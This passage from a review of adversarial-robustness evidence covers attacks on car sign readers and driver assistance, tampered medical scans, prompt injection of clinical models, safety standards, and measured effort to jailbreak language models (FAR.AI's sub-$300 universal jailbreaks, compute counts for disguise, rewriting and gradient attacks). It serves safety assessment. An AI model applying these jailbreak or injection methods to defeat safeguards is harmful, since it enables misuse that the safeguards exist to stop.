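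### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign reader of one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the stop-sign simulations, tested four recent cars from best-selling US brands. The team could not inspect the cars' software, so it made adversarial patterns using public models and tested whether those patterns also worked on the cars.

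One car recognized both stop signs and speed-limit signs, one recognized only stop signs, and two recognized only speed-limit signs, which gave five functions to attack. With three attack methods and two public models, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers tried each three times. Every attempt failed in 28 combinations and succeeded in the other two, both of which targeted stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested academic models.

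The 6.67% figure is an average across the cars, not any one car's chance of missing an altered sign. Four functions resisted every pattern, while the fifth failed every time against two of the six patterns. An attacker who knows which car is vulnerable can reuse a pattern that works. Each pattern was also tried only three times on each function. If an attack fails all three times, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

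The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of US cars that can read traffic signs. This figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. They drove at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park. They judged success by the sign display on the dashboard, so the tests do not show whether any car would have failed to brake.

Wang and colleagues think the low success rate may come partly from how the cars store signs. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car passed the sign's position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time. An attack that makes the car detect a false sign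 needs just one success, so a 10% chance at each of ten such moments gives it a 65% chance of working. When the researchers took this memory into account, some published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

However, memory does not explain why the two cars that read stop signs gave different results. The attacks fooled the car that had this memory, but all six patterns failed on the car without it. Patterns made on public models may work poorly on most commercial ones. That explanation would be less reassuring for a manufacturer, because an attacker who obtained the car's own model could make better patterns.

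### Rules, brakes and drivers

Other parts of a vehicle can override a model that an attack has fooled. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving programs from a public competition in CARLA, a driving simulator. Printed patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patterns designed to steer the car out of its lane fooled the models inside two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes.

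TCP and NEAT compare the model's chosen direction with the next GPS point on the route, and follow the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the attack made TCP's car leave its lane, but NEAT still resisted, probably because of its controller. The GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But it checks only direction, so it does not protect against a false command to stop, which could be dangerous in fast traffic. The study also assumed that the attacker could not alter the GPS signal.

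Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, examined what happens after an attack has fooled the model. They ran OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program with more than 10,000 users, in a simulator and altered its model's estimates of the distance to the car ahead, the curve of the road, or both. They altered these estimates by amounts that earlier studies had achieved with printed patterns. Without any safety measures, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each set of measures prevented.

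| Safety measures | Wrong distance | Wrong curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Emergency braking with the corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and software check on commands | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, software check and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

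Emergency braking prevented every distance accident when it had its own sensor, but fewer than a fifth when it used the same corrupted data as the rest of the car. A developer who counts emergency braking as a safeguard therefore has to show that one attack cannot mislead both the emergency braking and the rest of the car.

Extra safety measures can also interfere with each other. When both errors occurred, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with the software check and emergency braking prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. Emergency braking cannot be the whole explanation, because the driver with only the software check prevented just 38%. In another test, a machine-learning backup controller reduced forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but in 65.8% of runs the car then left its lane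 or hit a vehicle beside it.

OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs with no attack. Ten of those crashes were in the scenario where the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. The crashes would still have happened if its camera model had a perfect robustness score.

### Attacks designed for the whole vehicle

Evidence that the rest of a car can compensate for an attack on one component may not apply to attacks designed to account for the rest of the car. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacking car drives in front of the victim and shows it patterns on a display, adjusting them as the two cars move. In simulation, this led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 pairs of routes. The physical test used a small model car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and others in which patterns on the road surface made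 a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

Other attacks succeed only some of the time. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied false data sent between cars that share what their sensors detect. In one simulation where the attack failed, the tracker absorbed almost all of the false change, and in another the car had left enough room to brake comfortably. The paper concludes that the attack makes unsafe outcomes more frequent but does not guarantee them.

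Tests of whole systems also need a baseline without an attack. In *ReasonBreak* (2026), some attacks reduced the number of times a simulated car left the road. The driving model was already unstable on that measure without an attack, so the reduction was not a sign of robustness.

Component tests remain common despite these findings. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reported success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested traffic signs printed on A4 paper. Both measured whether recognition models made mistakes, which is not enough to predict how a car would drive.

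### Medical systems

In medicine, the attacker may be someone who handles the data legitimately. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes who would gain from an attack. US insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to the diagnoses and procedures they report, and some providers already exaggerate these to earn more. If an insurer used a model to approve claims, a dishonest provider could adjust the wording, the billing codes or an image until the model approved the claim.

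In one example from Finlayson and colleagues, changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" in a patient's notes lowers a model's estimate of opioid-abuse risk from high to low. Neither version is an obvious lie, so an auditor would find it hard to prove fraud. An auditor could prove that a doctor had submitted another patient's scan, so a dishonest doctor might prefer subtle changes even if swapping scans is easier. For images, Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint when the machine takes the picture, which would expose later changes even if the model were vulnerable to them.

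*CT-GAN* (Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) is the closest medical equivalent to a whole-vehicle test. With a hospital's permission, the researchers showed that an intruder could intercept scans on its network. They also used a neural network to add lung tumours to scans or remove them, and gave the altered scans to three radiologists, who diagnosed cancer in 99% of those with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. A classifier's robustness score would not cover this attack, because a classifier that reports an added tumour has classified the altered image correctly.

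*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested mammograms altered in a similar way. About 69% of the altered images fooled a diagnostic model, and five radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of them as fake. A radiologist who checks the model's answer is therefore only a partial safeguard.

Language models have different weaknesses. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short patient cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a test that does not exist. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. Telling them to use only validated information lowered the average from 66% to 44%. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models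 in oncology* (Clusmann and colleagues, 2025) placed hidden instructions in the material given to four models that read medical images, and all four were susceptible. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and neither study measured what a doctor would do with the answers.

These are all laboratory demonstrations, and none recorded harm to a patient. Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, raise only the possibility that small pixel changes could make a diagnostic system overlook a tumour. The lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety, because an altered scan would probably appear in a patient's records as an ordinary misdiagnosis. Without records of harm, nobody can use these success rates to estimate how many patients attackers have injured.

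### Whether tests resemble real attackers

Many robustness tests allow only changes too small for a person to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a realistic attacker who would have to obey that limit and found no convincing example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind can also blow them down.

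*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) includes evidence from phishing pages that had got past a company's image-based detector. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping logos, and did not appear to have used the gradient methods that dominate research. A developer who tests only small pixel changes could therefore report a high robustness score and still miss the attacks that customers face.

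This is good evidence about current attackers, but they may use simple tricks only because those tricks still work. Once developers block them, more elaborate methods become worthwhile. One skilled person can also compute a pattern that many others print. In the tests on commercial cars, the two successful patterns came from public models, and anyone with a copy of either pattern could have used it without doing any mathematics.

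Defenders of worst-case tests reply that these tests reveal faults that ordinary testing misses, whether or not a real attacker would use the same method. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, for example, false distance readings brought the car within about two metres of the vehicle ahead, and OpenPilot then stopped detecting that vehicle and accelerated into it. A test drive that always kept a safe distance would not have revealed this fault, but a driver who cuts in closely could trigger it. That is a good reason to run the tests, although an engineer still needs the operational profile to turn their results into a measure of risk.

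### Weather, noise and new equipment

If a model that resists attacks also copes better with fog or a new camera, developers could use one test for both. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 models trained for ImageNet. Models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually also more accurate on unfamiliar ones, so the researchers measured how far each model's accuracy on unfamiliar photographs exceeded what its ordinary score predicted. For example, if models that score 75% on the standard test usually score 63% on a new set of photographs, a model that scores 75% and 66% has an "effective robustness" of three percentage points.

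By this measure, robustness to artificial changes, including attacks and computer-generated noise, gave little or no robustness to natural changes in the photographs. Training on larger and more varied data helped only in some cases.

A connection does exist for random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate a model's error rate under noise to the distance of its nearest error. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, that distance is

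d = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)

where σ and Φ⁻¹ have the same meaning as in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. On an image with 150,528 values, the noise itself has a typical length of about 39, so a deliberate change can cause an error at less than a hundredth of that length. If the developer cuts the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, d rises only to about 0.37. A model can therefore become much safer under noise and still be nearly as easy to attack.

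Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training made classifiers better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. Adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on fine detail, which noise changes, and more on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog changes.

Later comparisons support a similar division. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 models and found a trade-off between resistance to attacks and resistance to some natural kinds of noise among models of the same design. Training first on larger data sets improved natural robustness. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the robust accuracy of 706 models under changed conditions. Robust accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar images,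 but the models that resisted attacks best on familiar images tended to remain the best. An attack score therefore helps a developer predict resistance to attacks in new conditions, but is a poor guide to ordinary accuracy there.

Testing a system on new equipment is a better guide to its performance there than measuring its adversarial robustness. Two medical systems had problems at new sites with no attacker involved. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a model on X-rays from two hospital systems. It ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from those systems, but 82% of the time at a third hospital. Beede and colleagues (2020) reported that when Google tested an eye-disease model in Thai clinics, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs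 as too poor to grade, often because of the lighting in the room.

Weather can also weaken a vehicle's defences without affecting its camera. Chen and colleagues repeated their simulations on slippery roads, with a driver, the software check and emergency braking that used the corrupted data. With half the normal grip, as in heavy rain, these measures prevented about as many accidents from curve errors as on a dry road. With a quarter of the normal grip, as on ice, the share of these accidents prevented fell from 47% to 18%, although the error in the model's output was the same.

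## What safety standards and regulators accept as evidence

Regulators and independent assessors rarely accept a test score on its own. In high-risk industries, a manufacturer usually has to present an argument that links the score to a particular harm and states its assumptions. Many of the standards for these arguments were written for conventional equipment, and they often leave deliberate attacks to a separate process.

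### From a hazard to a test result

A conventional safety case starts from a hazard, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian. Engineers set a limit on how often the hazard may occur and divide this allowance among the parts of the car, which gives each part its own requirement. They then test whether each part meets its requirement. The case also lists the assumptions behind these steps, such as which roads the car will use and whether the driver can step in.

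The limit often comes from a comparison with existing risks. Kläs and colleagues mention two such rules. "Positive risk balance" requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes. "Minimum endogenous mortality" allows it to add only a little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, states the target as a failure rate over time for a function that runs continuously, such as collision avoidance. For a function that someone triggers, such as an emergency shutdown, it uses a probability of failure per use.

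Engineers have so far applied these numbers to random faults, such as a part wearing out. Software doesn't wear out, and in the same state it gives the same output for the same input, so safety standards set no failure probability for it. They try to keep errors out through careful development instead. A trained model will still contain errors after careful development, and Kläs and colleagues therefore propose estimating how often inputs in use will trigger those errors and counting the result against the target. (The cell-based reliability model is one way to make that estimate.)

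*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists other assumptions of conventional safety engineering that learned systems break, including a responsible person who can take over, predictable behaviour, a well-defined operating environment and a complete specification before release. In its example, automated emergency braking has to react faster than any human can, so the driver cannot serve as a fallback. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still described gaps between the assurance of AI-based systems and that of conventional ones.

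### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

The most detailed public method for fitting a trained model into a safety case is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The developer decides which of the system's safety requirements the model must meet, turns them into measurable requirements, gathers suitable data, trains the model, verifies it on data that the training team has not seen, and tests it inside the complete system. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) discusses the use of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

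The guidance illustrates the first two stages with a pedestrian detector. The system-level requirement is that the detector identifies people on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This becomes a performance requirement, such as detecting a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and robustness requirements, such as working in every expected lighting condition and whatever the person's pose.

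"Robustness" here means coping with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for instance because of flooded roads or a failing sensor. The definition does not cover attackers. Security becomes a safety requirement only if it affects how dangerous the model's output can be. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from the model would meet that condition, but the developer has to recognise the threat and add the requirement.

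Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to an emergency-braking system in a simulator and published the whole safety case. They restricted the setting to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The two hazards they identified were missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which can also kill. They rated the first as easier to control because the driver can still brake. Rueß and Burton rule out the driver as a fallback for emergency braking, so a developer who agrees with them would have to demand a lower miss rate from the detector.

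Borg and colleagues set several numerical requirements for the detector. It may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and no more than 1% of five-image sequences may contain more than one miss. The second requirement is stricter, because a detector that missed pedestrians in 7% of images independently would miss two or more times in about 4% of sequences, four times the limit. On the developers' internal test data, the miss rate was about 0.3%, and 0.24% of sequences contained more than one miss.

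The model raised 444 false alarms in about 105,600 images, a rate of 0.42%, which exceeded the required limit of 0.1%. Borg and colleagues then added a second model that rejects unfamiliar images. False alarms fell to 13, while missed pedestrians rose from 173 to 193. The safety case was useful here because an overall accuracy figure would have hidden both the original failure and the small increase in missed pedestrians that came with fixing it.

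Borg and colleagues' safety case for a detector does not cover attacks. It follows ISO 21448, a vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a system is working as designed but is inadequate for the situation. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks, so they gave security a low priority. Carmakers handle attacks under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A detector's safety case can therefore be complete without covering adversarial examples.

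### Adding a claim about attacks

Suppose a carmaker wants to add such a claim. The threat is a printed poster beside the road that makes the detector miss people standing near it. The table sets out the reasoning in this invented case, from hazard to test, and shows where each step could fail.

| Step | Statement in the safety case | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian because a poster has hidden them from the camera | Attackers use something else, such as a projector |
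| Required failure rate | At most one such collision in a million encounters with a pedestrian in the car's path | Ordinary failures have already used up part of the allowance |
| Exposure | At most one encounter in 10,000 takes place near such a poster | People copy a poster that works, or put it up at a busy crossing |
| Rest of the car | Radar-based braking prevents nine in ten of the resulting collisions | The radar system waits for the camera to confirm a pedestrian |
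| Claim about the detector | It misses the pedestrian in at most 10% of encounters near a poster | The carmaker counts missed images, not encounters in which the car brakes too late |
| Test result | 20 misses in 300 encounters, with posters designed against this detector | A better attack causes more misses, or the test roads differ from real ones |

The numbers are consistent, since one in 10,000 times 10% times one in ten is one in a million. The test's 20 misses in 300 also give 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 10%. That confidence accounts only for random variation in which encounters the testers drew, not for the possibility that they missed a stronger attack.

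The exposure estimate is the weakest step. If posters turn up in one encounter in 1,000, the collision rate becomes one in 100,000, ten times the limit, even though the detector has not changed. AMLAS does not justify this number, because its argument covers only the model and assumes that the requirements from the rest of the system are correct, leaving the overall safety case to justify them. The radar figure also comes from outside the model's argument. In the driver-assistance tests by Chen and colleagues, emergency braking gave much less protection against false distance readings when it had no sensor of its own.

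A carmaker could try to replace the test with a mathematical proof, which AMLAS also accepts as evidence. But Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof that holds for one image when pixel values change by less than 0.06 gives users little information about how the model performs in rain. They want developers to translate the limit into terms that are meaningful in use. For a dirty lens, a developer can measure how much blur the detector tolerates and relate that to the dirt on the lens. Proofs are easier to use when the inputs are physical quantities. AMLAS gives the example of a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, for which researchers proved that certain regions contain no inconsistent alerts.

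### What the documents ask for

Six documents cover much of the ground between general standards and law. They differ in purpose, but none gives a minimum score under attack.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to assess a neural network's robustness. It sets out the kinds of properties a developer can try to prove, such as that the output stays the same across a stated range of inputs. The developer chooses the range and how many inputs must pass, so the standard makes two proofs easier to compare but provides no test of whether either is good enough for a use such as driving a car.

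ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the existing vehicle safety standards to AI. It calls for developers to derive requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle and to support them with an argument and evidence, much as AMLAS does. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in March 2023, covers autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case that addresses a list of topics, and it calls for developers to keep monitoring safety indicators after release. It does not set pass-or-fail criteria for the vehicle's performance.

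*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an early concept paper from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as the agency's first usable guidance for systems that assist a human. A second issue in March 2024 added systems that work in a team with a human. In that issue, EASA asks applicants to show that a model is stable and robust, and to identify AI-specific security threats. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI trustworthiness.

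The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report performance measures such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device correctly identifies) with their statistical uncertainty. Its cybersecurity section mentions inputs altered to deceive a model but sets no required score for handling them. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, although US law separately requires makers of connected devices to plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities.

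Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the six texts with the force of law. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It uses "robustness" mainly to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Developers must state their system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but the article doesn't set a minimum score or specify how strong an attack the system must withstand.

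| Document | Metric | Threshold | Attack strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Describes properties to prove | Left to developer | Developer chooses the range of inputs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Left to developer | Left to developer | Left to developer |
| UL 4600 | Developer defines safety indicators | Left to developer | Left to developer |
| EASA concept paper | Left to developer | Left to developer | Left to developer |
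| FDA draft guidance | Suggests measures of ordinary performance | None for attacks | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developer declares accuracy metrics | "Appropriate" level | Names types of attack only |

An EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own legislation, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the pedestrian detector. But lawmakers have to take Article 15's requirements into account when they write vehicle rules.

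Harmonised standards are supposed to define "appropriate" more precisely. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. No harmonised standard for testing robustness under the Act existed when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and late standards were a main reason for the proposal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness and another on cybersecurity. Following an international standard such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not by itself create a presumption of compliance.

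### Borrowing a target from hardware

Without a pass mark for attacks, a researcher who wants one can borrow it from older standards. Meyers and colleagues (2023) did this for image classifiers. They used one model for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and one for CIFAR-10, and tested hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences. Each attack tried to alter the same 100 images. They then calculated

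failure rate = misclassified images / seconds the model took to classify all the images

The limits taken from the standards are 10⁻⁹ failures per second for systems that can kill and 10⁻⁶ for those that pose any risk of harm. The true failure rate was estimated to lie between 10⁻⁴ per second, based on unaltered images, and the rate under attack, which was roughly 0.1 per second for the digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. Every configuration missed the target by a wide margin, and the CIFAR-10 rate under attack was 11 orders of magnitude above the stricter limit.

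One reason to use adversarial attacks is that ordinary testing is so slow. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 10⁻⁹ times per second, the rule of three requires about three billion seconds, or 95 years, of testing without a failure. Attacking 100 images takes minutes and can give enough evidence to reject a bad model. Passing on all 100 wouldn't be enough to approve a model, because its failure rate could still be up to 3% per image.

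The calculation is flawed because it divides by the time the computer takes to classify the images, so a faster computer gets a higher failure rate for the same mistakes. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that defences improved the failure rate mainly by making the model slower. In a car, the camera determines how many images the model classifies each second. Their model misclassified 0.17% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, which at 30 images a second would mean about one error every 20 seconds, however fast the processor is. Their lower figure of 10⁻⁴ per second seems to come from the share of errors per image, which equals a rate per second only if the camera takes one picture a second.

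They also misjudged the target. In ISO 26262, the vehicle standard for faults in electronics, the strictest target for random hardware failures is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about 3 × 10⁻¹² per second. This is more than 300 times stricter than their limit, so using it would make the models look even worse. But it covers failures that can violate a safety goal of the vehicle, such as braking when necessary, and one misclassified image usually does not. In the stop-sign simulations by Wang and colleagues, the car could still stop when the detector missed most images of the sign.

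Meyers and colleagues excluded defences that rely on a separate attack detector, arguing that every component has to meet the standard in isolation. Hawkins and colleagues take the opposite view. Under AMLAS, a backup that does not use machine learning can reduce what the model itself has to achieve, and the safety case should document this. Their view is more convincing, and it matches how engineers usually treat redundancy.

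### Attacks and random faults

A hardware target limits failures per hour of ordinary operation, whereas a failure rate under attack assumes that somebody is already attacking. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), ISO 21448 treats a system as acceptable if it behaves safely on a large enough share of inputs, with each input weighted by how likely it is in use. A measured failure rate reflects that share only if the test weights inputs the same way, but an attack deliberately puts all the weight on inputs that fail.

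Meyers and colleagues reply that dust, lens flare and low light can produce harmful changes by accident, so the rate under attack is an upper limit on the rate in use. That limit could be far too high to be useful, because accidental changes rarely line up in the most harmful direction. It could also be too low, because fog or a dirty lens can change an image much more than their attacks were allowed to. They concede that their attacks may not be the strongest possible, which is another reason not to treat the rate under attack as an upper limit.

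A fair comparison must include the probability that an attack happens at all. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2023) divides an attack into conventional steps, such as gaining access, and steps specific to machine learning. It combines the model's error rate, measured in experiments, with the other steps to estimate an overall probability. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that most research on attacks starts with the attacker already in position. An attacker usually has to study the target first, and simple detection can notice this and stop the attack before it begins.

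If an attack on a car succeeds half the time and the target is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the carmaker can tolerate two attacks per 100 million hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, covers 36.5 million hours a year. The fleet would meet the target only if it faced fewer than one attack a year in total.

Engineers cannot estimate the hourly probability of an attack from past failures, as they can for a worn part, because attackers choose when to act and attack more often once a method works. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore rates the feasibility of an attack from very low to high and does not require an hourly probability. A developer can still use the hardware target to calculate how rare attacks would have to be for the system to qualify, then judge whether that rate is plausible. If recorded attacks are already more frequent than that, the developer cannot claim that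 the system meets the target.

### Fixed thresholds

Some people want regulators to set a numerical threshold for robustness. FAR.AI, for example, has proposed a minimum standard for the safeguards on language models. The case for a threshold is strongest where developers design their own tests. The developers of most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke could in good faith have called their original results "appropriate". If the attack and the required score are fixed, a buyer can compare two products, and an authority can show that a company has broken the rule without first winning an argument between experts.

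The main objection is that companies will optimise for the test and the test will become outdated. Thermometer encoding, an image defence that Athalye and colleagues re-tested in 2018, shows how serious this problem could be. If a rule at the time had required 70% robust accuracy on the test the defence's developers used, thermometer encoding would have passed. The plain adversarially trained model would probably have failed, although it held up better in the repeat test.

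Developers can also reuse a threshold outside the setting it came from. AMLAS includes an accuracy of 0.93 in an example, and states that its examples only clarify the text. Borg and colleagues adopted the figure as a requirement for their simulated car. They checked that it suited their system, but a developer in a hurry might skip that step. Whether 93% is enough depends on the car's speed, the distance at which the misses occur and whether they are consecutive. A single threshold for all detectors would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

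A regulator can avoid part of this problem by fixing the score and letting the attack change. The rule might require a detector to keep a stated accuracy under the best attack known on the day of the test, and to be retested when someone publishes a better attack. Companies would lose some certainty, because an unchanged product could pass in March and fail in June. This is a bigger problem for a car that takes years to develop than for a language model whose developer can update it in a week.

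Kläs and colleagues suggest another way to discourage developers from working only to pass the test. Their safety case requires developers both to meet the numerical target and to show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A company that met the target but ignored a cheap fix for a newly published attack would therefore fail. Deciding what is reasonable brings back some of the expert judgement that a threshold was supposed to remove, but the threshold would still exclude the worst products while experts debate the rest.

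## Safety cases built on the effort needed to defeat safeguards

None of the standards in the previous section sets a minimum score for a system under attack, and adaptive attacks defeated most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. Even if a safeguard can be defeated, its developer can still measure how much time, skill and money that takes. Computer-security specialists call the computing effort needed to break a system its work factor, and ask whether a realistic attacker has the resources for it.

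A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in two commercial models and spent under $300 in usage fees for each jailbreak, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Whether $300 is enough to deter an attacker depends on the harm. It would deter someone who wants an insulting poem about a colleague, but not a fraudster who expects to steal $50,000.

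### Measuring the attacker's computation

Suppose one model complies with a harmful request at once, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts, although the second took ten times as many attempts to defeat. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) distinguishes such cases by counting the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. The count includes running the target model, any second model that helps to write the attack, and a judge model that checks the answers. Running a model takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens.

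They tried three attacks on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to ten steps per request. The first attack disguises the request in standard ways, the second has another language model rewrite it after each refusal, and the third is a gradient search. The table gives the average effort per request, in trillions of operations, at which half of the requests had succeeded. "Not reached" means fewer than half succeeded within ten steps.

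| Model | Stock disguises | Rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters), before assistant training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferred answers | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
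| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3, same size, extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Tulu 3 was most robust after the training stage in which it learned from example answers. The two later stages halved the effort that stock disguises needed. A developer who tests a model before its last stage of training therefore cannot assume that the result holds for the final model. Extra safety training on Qwen3 raised the effort needed for the two less demanding attacks, but the gradient search's success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%.

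An attacker will normally choose the method that works with the least effort. On the final Tulu 3, the gradient search needs about 20 times as much computation as stock disguises, so a developer who reported only the gradient result would overstate the effort an attacker needs by that factor. Averages over all requests can also mislead, because the effort varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm within one model.

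The effort for the gradient search also rises 20-fold from the small Qwen2.5 model to the large one, but most of the increase comes from the compute needed for each step. The large model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes up to 14 times as much compute even if the model is no more robust.

All of these budgets are small. A gradient run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or about one to three minutes per request, so a model was marked "not reached" if the attack failed within about three minutes. The attack tried 128 candidates in each of ten steps, whereas a full-length version makes 256,000 queries.

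The totals do not fit the stated accounting either. The judge has 8 billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens per check, so each check takes about 32 trillion operations. That is more than the total reported for most of the stock-disguise attacks, so the comparisons are probably more reliable than the totals. Operation counts also leave out the attacker's time and skill, which may be what a beginner has least of.

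### From red-team hours to expected harm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published its principles for safeguard evaluation in February 2025. They divide the work into five steps:

1. State which harm the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work, including red-teaming by capable and motivated testers.
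4. Plan how to go on assessing them after release.
5. Argue from the evidence and the plan that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI, apply these steps to an invented developer. The developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. Experts have to establish separately that the assistant creates no serious risk in other ways, such as by helping skilled teams.

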